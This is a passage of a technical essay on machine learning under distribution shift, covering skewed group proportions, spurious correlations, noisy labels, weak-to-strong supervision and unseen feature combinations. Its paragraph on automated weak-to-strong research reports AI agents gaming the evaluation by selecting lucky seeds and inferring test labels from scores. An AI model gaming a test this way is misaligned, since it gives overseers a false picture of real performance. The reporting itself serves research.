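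$$R_Q(\hat\theta) - R_Q(\theta^*) \lesssim \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_Q\, I_P^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

Here $I_P$ and $I_Q$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters. The numerator is large when predictions made in deployment depend on parameters that the training data constrain only weakly. Ge and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method using the same data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

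Suppose the linear regression in their example has ten features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. If the inputs have the same distribution in use, the numerator is 10. If the average input moves a distance of 5, the numerator rises to 35, so a developer needs 3.5 times as many examples for the same accuracy. Training still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

Another of their examples needs no overlap. The training inputs lie on the surface of a sphere and the inputs in use lie on a shifted copy of it, so almost none of the inputs in use could have appeared in training. The method still works because the proof assumes that one known formula holds on both spheres, and the training data are enough to determine its parameters, but a developer who has no such formula needs overlap.

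Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, as their theorem requires. But the theorem also requires that the training loss have a single minimum and that examples be plentiful. For logistic regression, the proof requires a number of examples that grows with the fourth power of the number of features, although they say this bound may not be tight. A large neural network usually has many settings that fit its training data equally well, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them training will find.

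### When the model is too simple

Now suppose the clinic's model ignores the patient's group. It must make the same prediction for everyone with the blood result, so it cannot express the true relation, and the proportions start to matter. In the archive, 90% of the records come from group A, so ordinary training produces a prediction of $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 13\%$. Leaving group C aside, A makes up seven ninths of the clinic's current patients and B two ninths, so the right average for them is 16.7%.

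The remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by the density ratio $w(x)$. The weighted average has the right expected value, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}[\ell(f(x),y)] = R_Q(f).$$

Shimodaira showed that when the model class is too simple, the density ratio becomes the best choice of weight as the data grow. Ge and colleagues proved that in some such cases ordinary training converges on the wrong answer, while weighted training converges on the best answer the model class allows.

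That best answer can still be poor. Weighting moves the clinic's model from 13% to 16.7%, which is right on average but too high for group A and far too low for group B. Adding the patient's group to the model's inputs would give 10% for group A and 40% for group B without any weights. If the model class is already rich enough, weighting doesn't help in this way and generally makes the estimates less precise.

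### What weighting costs

Write $\alpha_g$ for group $g$'s share of the training records and $\gamma_g$ for its share of the patients in use. Every record from the group gets the weight $\gamma_g/\alpha_g$. For the clinic's two groups,

$$w_A = \frac{7/9}{0.9} \approx 0.86, \qquad w_B = \frac{2/9}{0.1} \approx 2.22.$$

Uneven weights make an average less stable, because it depends more heavily on a few records. Suppose the losses are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average of $n$ losses has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / n^2$, and a plain average of $m$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of records drawn in the right proportions that would be equally informative:

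$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{\sum_g \gamma_g^2/\alpha_g}.$$

For the clinic, the sum of squared weights is $9{,}000 \times 0.86^2 + 1{,}000 \times 2.22^2$, or about 11,660 before rounding the weights. Dividing $10{,}000^2$ by this gives about 8,600. The skew in the archive costs the clinic only a seventh of its data. The cost grows quickly as group B becomes rarer:

| Group B records among 10,000 | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
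|---|---|---|
| 2,222 (the right share) | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 8,600 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 22 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 222 | 200 |

When B is very rare, the effective sample size is close to $n_B/\gamma_B^2$, or about 20 times the number of B records, however many A records the clinic has. With no B records, the weight would be infinite.

The figure of 8,600 applies to an average over both groups. Anything true only of group B must still be learned from 1,000 records, and weighting cannot add to them.

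### A group's own records and everyone else's

How well a model serves a small group depends on how much it can learn about that group from other people. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe this with a power law. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the total, the group's error is roughly

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

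The first term shrinks only with more examples from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more examples from any group. $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data is added.

One of their examples shows where the two terms come from. Suppose a disease score depends on $d$ measurements in the same way for everyone, but each group has its own baseline. Everyone's records help to estimate the effects of the measurements, but only a group's own records help to estimate its baseline. The avoidable error is then the sum of a term proportional to $1/n_g$, from estimating the baseline, and a term of order $d/n$, from estimating the effects.

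With 20 measurements and the unstated constant set to 1, the avoidable error for group B, which has 1,000 of the 10,000 records, is $0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003$ times the noise variance. A separate model trained on group B alone would have an avoidable error of about 0.021, seven times as much. But if the archive had only 10 B records, the shared model's avoidable error for group B would be 0.102, nearly all of it from the baseline. More records from group A would barely reduce this error, because other groups' data can substitute for a group's own only in learning what the groups have in common.

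Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets. In one, a network classified birds, horses, cars and planes as moving by air or by land. The second term vanished, so extra pictures of vehicles did not help with animals, and halving the error on animals took about 4.4 times as many pictures of animals. In a collection of skin lesions, images of older patients improved results for patients under 55, but images of patients under 55 did not improve results for older patients. For ratings of history and fantasy books, both terms mattered. The fitted constants are rough. When the researchers used small pilot samples of book reviews to plan a training set eight times as large, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten trials.

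They also varied each group's share of the training set while keeping the set's total size the same. Average error hardly changed across a wide middle range of shares. It rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, and when less than 20% of the lesions came from older patients. Importance weighting helped most when one group was very scarce. It made little difference on two datasets where the model was a random forest, and increased the error on book ratings.

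Under the power law with equal constants and $p = 1$, average error is lowest when training shares are proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_g}$ rather than to the population shares $\gamma_g$. For the clinic, the best share for group B is about 35% of the records, although B makes up only 22% of the patients in the two groups. This is because the first few hundred records from a small group reduce its error far more than the same number added to a large one.

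Rolf and colleagues found an exception to the law's assumption that extra data from other groups never does harm. Of their 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. When they left that study out of training, the model's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5% on images from the other studies. They suggest that differences in the labels may be part of the reason. The model could also have learned to treat that study's style of photograph as a sign of a benign lesion, which would be a spurious correlation.

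### Waterbirds, and counterexamples that a network memorises

A spurious correlation with a few counterexamples is also a case of skewed proportions, because every combination of label and shortcut is present but some are rare. The standard test is Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) compared ordinary training with two versions that showed the network each of four groups equally often. One version used the true groups, which are the four combinations of bird and background, and the other used groups that Kumar inferred.

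| Group | Training pictures | Ordinary training | Rebalanced, inferred groups | Rebalanced, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The poor result of ordinary training does not refute the theory. The bird is visible in every picture, all four combinations occur, and a modern network can distinguish the two kinds of bird. But the network can also reach a near-perfect training score by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions. The training loss is about the same either way, so minimising it does little to favour using the bird.

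Rebalancing penalises the shortcut more heavily, because each waterbird on land appears about 21 times as often as it otherwise would. By the formula for effective sample size, the 4,795 pictures are then equivalent to only about 650 for estimating the average loss over the four groups. Worst-group accuracy still rises by 28.5 points, while accuracy on the common combinations falls by two or three. Kumar's network had already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped it learn about birds from so few counterexamples.

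Kumar inferred the groups by blurring each training picture and checking whether the trained network changed its answer. This assumes that a memorised answer is more fragile than one that follows a general rule. Blurring changed the answers for about 70% of the pictures with rare combinations, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% of those with common ones. Most of the flagged pictures were still false alarms, because common combinations far outnumber rare ones. Kumar tested the method on only one dataset, with one training run for each version.

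Another well-known remedy, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), minimises the error on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it while the group's loss is high. It needs strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters, or early stopping to keep the network from memorising the rare examples. Once the network has memorised them, their loss is nearly zero, and multiplying it by a large weight has almost no effect.

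### When only a handful of counterexamples exist

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested such remedies with far less data. For four of their five tasks, they used 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, and made the shortcut agree with the label in 98% of them. Each rare combination had eight pictures for training and two for choosing between versions of the model. They first trained a network normally, then tried to correct it. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when the methods had the true group labels, where guessing would score 50%.

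| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Retraining the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Blond hair; sex | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Tumour; hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

In the first four rows, neither method did much better than guessing on the worst group. The follicle data, which the researchers left unaltered, had 93 training pictures in the smallest group, and both methods helped there.

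The two validation pictures caused a separate problem. A model that is right half the time on a rare group will get both pictures right a quarter of the time, so about five out of 20 such candidates will appear perfect. A model that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of the two pictures 19% of the time, and the developer may discard it. Delzer and Bender saw this happen with another correction method on the hair-colour task, where the version with the best validation score did not do best on the large test set.

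The comparison puts both remedies at a disadvantage. Developers normally use group DRO from the start of training, and retrain the last layer on pictures the network has not seen, but here the network had already memorised most of them. The most consistent method in the study, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, reached 88.3% on the squares and 51.2% on the smiles. It generates altered pictures that change the network's answer, uses a teacher model to check whether the true answer changed too, and adds the pictures where it did not to the training data as extra counterexamples. The teacher was trained on balanced data, so this method had information that the others lacked.

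### Which groups to name

Group-based remedies also depend on which groups someone chooses. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that did worse for one sex, even after the data was balanced by sex. Men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. When other researchers balanced the test data for those objects, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

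Alloula and colleagues recreated the situation in four datasets of images and text. In their X-ray version, the label was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The shortcut agreed with the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. They then trained models with different choices of groups. Averaged over two reweighting methods, the results for the two sexes, or the equivalent attribute in the other datasets, were:

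| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-served group | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, label and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing the shortcut (a pacemaker) against the label (disease) most helped the sex for which the model performed worse. Each sex already made up half of the data, so balancing by sex left the link between pacemaker and disease intact. Grouping by sex reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, but the average loss in the table is smaller than the variation between training runs. The main harm from choosing the wrong groups was therefore the missed improvement.

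Wrong group labels did less damage than grouping by the wrong attribute. The methods performed almost as well when up to 10% of the labels were wrong, and splitting the groups more finely did no harm. But the researchers had built the shortcut themselves, so they knew which attribute to group by. Developers often don't, and Delzer and Bender could not recover usable groups automatically for four of the nine versions of their datasets.

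Training on varied counterexamples may reduce the need to identify every shortcut. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 spurious correlations that mislead vision-language models, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. The models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored at most 37.9% on the original questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained one small model on synthetic counterexamples to some of the correlations. Its accuracy on others rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. The obvious answer is wrong in every one of these questions, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would raise its score on this test but make it less accurate elsewhere.

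### The conditions for tolerating a skew

Training on skewed proportions leads to a good model when four conditions hold:

1. The label depends on the input in the same way in training and in use, and the training labels are correct. If groups with otherwise identical records need different predictions, the records must state the group.
2. Every kind of input met in use could also have appeared in training, unless the developer has good reason to trust a formula beyond the data.
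3. The model class can express the true relation. If it can't, the developer has to weight the examples by the density ratio and accept the best compromise the class allows.
4. The rarest group has enough examples to teach the model whatever is peculiar to that group, and the training method learns from them instead of memorising them. This includes the counterexamples to any shortcut.

A developer can rarely confirm the last two in advance, but a test can take their place. If $R_g(f)$ is the model's error rate on group $g$, its error rate in use is

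$$R_Q(f) = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g(f).$$

If the error rate is at most 5% in every group, it is at most 5% overall, whatever the proportions in the training data and however the model reached its answers. To measure a group's error rate reliably, we need enough test records from that group, and they must resemble the members the model will be used on, including how often any shortcut holds among them. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 90%, a test on 100 members has a standard error of 3 percentage points, while a test on two can only give 0%, 50% or 100%.

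## When wrong labels and missing combinations can be overcome

Skewed proportions do little lasting harm when the labels are correct and every kind of input appears in training. Models can sometimes still learn the right answers when many labels are wrong, depending on the pattern of the errors. They can also sometimes recognise combinations of features that never occurred together in training, depending on how the features combine.

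### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose the clinic asks an odd number $n$ of doctors to diagnose the same patient and goes with the majority. If each doctor is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Now suppose one patient in five has an unusual presentation that misleads every doctor, and each doctor errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each doctor is still wrong 30% of the time, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$, but voting helps much less.

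| Number of doctors | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if a fifth of patients mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 20.0% |

Most training sets have only one label per record, so nobody holds a vote. But a model that pools similar records has much the same effect. Let $\pi$ be the true probability of disease among patients with a certain record, and suppose each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of these patients whose label is "diseased" is then $\tilde\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\pi + \varepsilon(1-\pi)$, which rearranges to

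$$\tilde\pi - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\pi - \tfrac12\right).$$

If fewer than half the labels are wrong, $\tilde\pi$ is on the same side of one half as $\pi$, so the diagnosis that is more likely according to the recorded labels is also more likely to be true. The estimated risks are still distorted. With 20% of labels flipped, a true risk of 10% looks like 26%, so a clinic that treats everyone whose risk is above 20% would treat these patients by mistake.

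Systematic errors can change the diagnosis as well. If the clinic's doctors miss 40% of the cases in group B and never diagnose the disease in a healthy patient, then $\tilde\pi = 0.6\,\pi$. A group B patient with a 70% chance of having the disease gets a prediction of 42%, and the model classifies the patient as healthy. More records from the same doctors make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

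Pooling also works only if the model averages over similar records. A network that memorises every label, as some did in the satellite-image experiments with noisy labels, loses this protection.

### A chess program that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, using only those played by humans rated below a ceiling. The networks received the moves and results as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

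Such a network assigns probabilities to the possible next moves, and a setting called *temperature* determines how the program chooses among them. At a temperature of 1 it draws a move at random in proportion to the probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues calculated these ratings from 300 games per network against a chess engine, so the comparison with human players is indirect.

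They also prove when this can happen. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data on every position, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A perfect imitator learns the average of these probabilities, $\bar f$. If $R$ is the expected reward, then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

so at a temperature of 1 the imitator cannot beat the best player. Lowering the temperature far enough lets it do so exactly when always choosing the most probable move would beat the best player. Zhang and colleagues give two situations in which this holds. In one, a single player knows the right move but sometimes plays at random. In the other, each player is an expert in one kind of position and plays at random elsewhere, and the test includes at least two of those kinds.

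For example, suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split equally among four blunders. Most players go wrong, but the best move is still the most common, so a low-temperature program will play it. If the 60% all make the same blunder, the program will make that blunder every time.

Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gains came mainly from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the program was avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less varied. The variety of moves in common positions fell as the ceiling rose, but three datasets are too few to establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions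 beyond human experts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of independent errors more directly, using made-up facts about fictional people and places. The researchers simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made their own random mistakes. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer didn't need a majority, because about 20 experts agreed on it while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

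Real experts often share misconceptions, and then the most common answer may be wrong. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, a necessary condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ came from $a$. In other words, the better-informed expert must tend to supply more of the text on a question. With enough such experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. A medical archive would benefit in the same way if specialists made most of the diagnoses in their own fields.

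### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

A model can also correct its labels by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this situation, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model label examples and then trained a much larger one on those labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

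$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, a version of GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the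 label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The students had already learned a great deal from pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. These results do not show that the flawed labels alone contained the right answers.

Given unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover nothing. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even within a single pass through the data. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have increased recovery by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes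 than smaller ones did.

The clearest evidence on the pattern of errors comes from a smaller experiment with science questions, in which simple classifiers worked from a language model's internal features:

- When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor.
- When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were equally inaccurate, the student did much better than its labels.
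- When they added random flips to the labels of one such supervisor, the student got back to roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

As in the majority vote, the random errors cancelled and the shared ones remained.

### Better methods, and an unfamiliar supervisor

The supervisors in those experiments labelled the same kind of data they had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead had an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones. The student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. They got better results with several supervisors. The student first trained on examples that all the supervisors labelled alike, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor, and it usually gave the most weight to the best one. This method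 beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. However, agreement is a poor guide when every supervisor makes the same mistake, and re-weighting cannot produce an answer that none of them gave.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by proving upper and lower bounds on the student's error. The student is limited mainly by the supervisor's errors, including misplaced confidence, and by training too long on the supervisor's labels.

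Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was correct, then kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, the supervisor scored 43.1%, and a student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before training. Training raised the student's score to 74.7% with unfiltered labels, 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with correct labels. In six of eight such comparisons, students trained on filtered labels did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, within statistical error.

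This method removes wrong labels, so the student has fewer errors to overcome, but it needs some correct labels from a related source to train the filter. Those labels can come from a different set of questions, though the filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The clinic would need reliable diagnoses for at least some patients, and would have to check that the filter recognises mistakes about group B.

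In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the whole problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap, while nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the test set in effect served as a validation set, and some agents exploited this by selecting lucky random seeds or working out test labels from the scores. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding, but another good one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger commercial model, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

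### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

A combination is missing when each of its parts appears in training but the parts never appear together. Overlap then fails for the combination even though it holds for each part. Handling such cases is called *compositional generalisation*, and the SCAN commands were an early test of it in language.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Madan, Henry and colleagues studied whether a network can recognise objects from angles missing from its training pictures. For example, a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side might have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

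One of their datasets has computer-generated street scenes with five car models, and they sorted the scenes into five ranges of viewing angle. This gives a grid of 25 combinations. They reserved five for testing, one from each row and each column, so that every model and every range of angles still appeared in training. They trained networks on varying numbers of the other 20 combinations, always with the same total number of pictures. Each network had to name both the car model and the range of angles. They repeated the experiment with photographs of toy vehicles and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

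As the number of training combinations rose, accuracy on the reserved combinations improved substantially, although the total number of pictures did not change. Accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat, since each now had fewer pictures and the task was more varied. To check whether the improvement came only from including angles closer to the reserved ones, Madan and colleagues repeated the test, starting with the closest angles and adding more and more distant ones. Accuracy still rose.

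They also compared one network that learned both tasks with two separate networks, one for the car and one for the angle. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did far better on the reserved ones. Xavier Boix, the senior researcher, said the team at first took this result for a bug (Zewe, 2022, *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, MIT news article). Separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat an enlarged shared one, so size does not explain the result.

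Madan and colleagues propose that networks succeed when their neurons specialise, some responding to one car from any angle and others to one angle for any car. They score a car neuron by

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S \times I}, \qquad S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

Here $\hat a$ is the neuron's average response to its preferred car, and $\bar a$ is its average response to the other cars. $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred car across angles. All responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. A neuron scores 0.8 if its response to Thunderbirds averages 0.9 and varies between 0.8 and 1 with the angle, and its response to other cars averages 0.1. A neuron that responds only to Thunderbirds seen from the front scores zero.

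Like accuracy, the scores rose with the variety of combinations and were higher in separate networks. This makes specialisation a plausible mechanism, but it is a correlation, and some other effect of varied data could have raised both the scores and accuracy.

### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of data from its variety and also tested pretrained models. In one experiment, a network had to identify three digits in three colours, but saw each digit in only two of the colours during training. Its accuracy on digits was nearly perfect for familiar pairs and about 78% lower for the missing ones, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because each colour had appeared with only two digits, so a network that used colour as a clue would rule out the correct digit.

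If each digit appears equally often in $k$ colours and each colour appears with $k$ digits, guessing the digit from its colour is right $1/k$ of the time. Adding more pictures of the same pairs does not change how often the guess is right, but adding new pairs makes it right less often. Accordingly, when Uselis and colleagues used four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. When training covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

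Uselis and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the features of pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. These classifiers did better on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved as the training combinations became more varied. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. The researchers chose among versions of their models by test accuracy, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

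Even huge training sets leave out many combinations. Phrases such as "melted apple" are rare or absent in LAION-400M, which was used to train the open version of CLIP. Changing the network's design may help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained over 5,000 vision models and report a design that improves accuracy by 23% over the baselines. This design adds 16% more parameters, compared with 600% for one that separates the attributes completely.

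### Why the right rule can win

Training tends to favour simple rules over complicated ones. Random label errors follow no simple rule, but shared errors often follow one, such as "diagnose group B less often", and learning it lowers the training loss.

Simplicity also helps with missing combinations. A network needs $n^2$ entries to memorise every pairing of $n$ objects and $n$ angles, but only $2n$ if it handles objects and angles separately. When training includes few combinations, memorising them or using a shortcut may be even simpler. As training includes more combinations, these alternatives become more complicated or less accurate.

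Abreu and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts. Their model had to answer questions that joined two facts known to different experts. For example, one expert knew who wrote a book and another knew where that author was born. As the researchers added examples joining two facts that the same expert knew, accuracy on the questions spanning two experts rose to 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Accuracy passed 60% when the model first wrote down the connecting fact, which split each unfamiliar question into two familiar ones.

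A network's design can also help it learn the right rule. In Madan and colleagues' experiment with digits in different positions, the network's final layer pooled information from the whole picture, which made position matter less. Without that layer, its recognition of digits in unseen positions fell to the baseline.

Sometimes the rest of the data determines the missing case. Suppose a network represents a picture by adding a vector $u$ for the car to a vector $v$ for the angle. Then

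$$u_{\text{Ford}} + v_{\text{side}} = (u_{\text{Ford}} + v_{\text{front}}) + (u_{\text{Lancer}} + v_{\text{side}}) - (u_{\text{Lancer}} + v_{\text{front}}).$$

If a model represents each combination as the sum of one vector per value, three familiar combinations are enough to work out the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are additive in this way and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to get every unseen combination right. In their experiments, the networks that did best had nearly additive representations, while the pretrained models' representations were only partly additive.

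### When the parts interact

The calculation fails when the effect of one part depends on the other. Suppose the clinic wants to predict the risk of internal bleeding for patients taking two drugs, X and Y. Its records include patients who took neither drug or only one, but nobody who took both.

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | 2% | 5% |
| With X | 4% | No records |

Let $a$ be 1 for patients who take X and 0 for everyone else, and let $b$ be the same for Y. A general formula for the risk, in percent, is

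$$\text{risk} = 2 + 2a + 3b + \gamma\,ab.$$

The records determine the first three numbers. But $ab$ is zero for every patient in the archive, so $\gamma$ has no effect on the training loss. If $\gamma = 0$, a patient who takes both drugs has a 7% risk. If each drug makes the other more dangerous, $\gamma$ could be 23 and the risk 30%. Both formulas fit the archive perfectly, however many records it contains, and a learner that prefers simpler formulas will choose $\gamma = 0$ whether or not it is true.

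Testing the model on other missing combinations would not show whether it is right about X with Y. The model might correctly predict the risk for patients who take X with a third drug, Z, after training on patients who took each separately. That would show that X and Z don't interact much, and if it held for many pairs, the clinic could expect most pairs to be safe. But the risk of X with Y depends on how those two drugs interact in the body. To estimate it, the clinic needs either pharmacological knowledge or data from patients who took both. Even 20 such patients would be informative, since about six would bleed if the risk were 30% and one or two if it were 7%.

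## Why a wholly missing group defeats both learning and testing

The clinic's archive at least shows what drugs X and Y do separately, but it has no information about group C. That group makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients, yet none of the 10,000 training records comes from it.

### Two rules that fit equally well

Suppose again that among patients with a certain blood result, 10% of group A and 40% of group B have the disease. Two rules for predicting a patient's risk both give these rates for groups A and B, but for a group C patient with the same blood result, the first gives 10% and the second 60%. Like the two formulas for drugs X and Y, these rules fit the archive equally well and score the same on any test set from it.

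Bayes' theorem shows how far the archive $D$ should change anyone's opinion of the two rules, $f_1$ and $f_2$:

$$\frac{\Pr(f_1 \mid D)}{\Pr(f_2 \mid D)} = \frac{\Pr(D \mid f_1)}{\Pr(D \mid f_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(f_1)}{\Pr(f_2)} = \frac{\Pr(f_1)}{\Pr(f_2)}.$$

Both rules give the archive the same probability, so the ratio $\Pr(D \mid f_1)/\Pr(D \mid f_2)$ equals 1. A doctor who thought the first rule nine times as likely as the second before seeing the data should still think so afterwards. Statisticians say the data do not *identify* the risk in group C. Choosing between the rules requires an assumption, whether a doctor states it openly or a learning algorithm has it built in.

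Reweighting can't make up for the absence of group C, because the density ratio for that group is undefined. Ten million more records from groups A and B would not change this ratio.

### The range that a 95% score allows

Now suppose the clinic's model is right for 95% of patients in group A and 95% in group B. If $a_C$ is its accuracy on group C, its accuracy on all the clinic's patients is

$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times a_C = 85.5\% + 0.1\,a_C.$$

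| Accuracy on group C | Accuracy on all the clinic's patients | Accuracy on a test set from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 100% | 95.5% | 95% |

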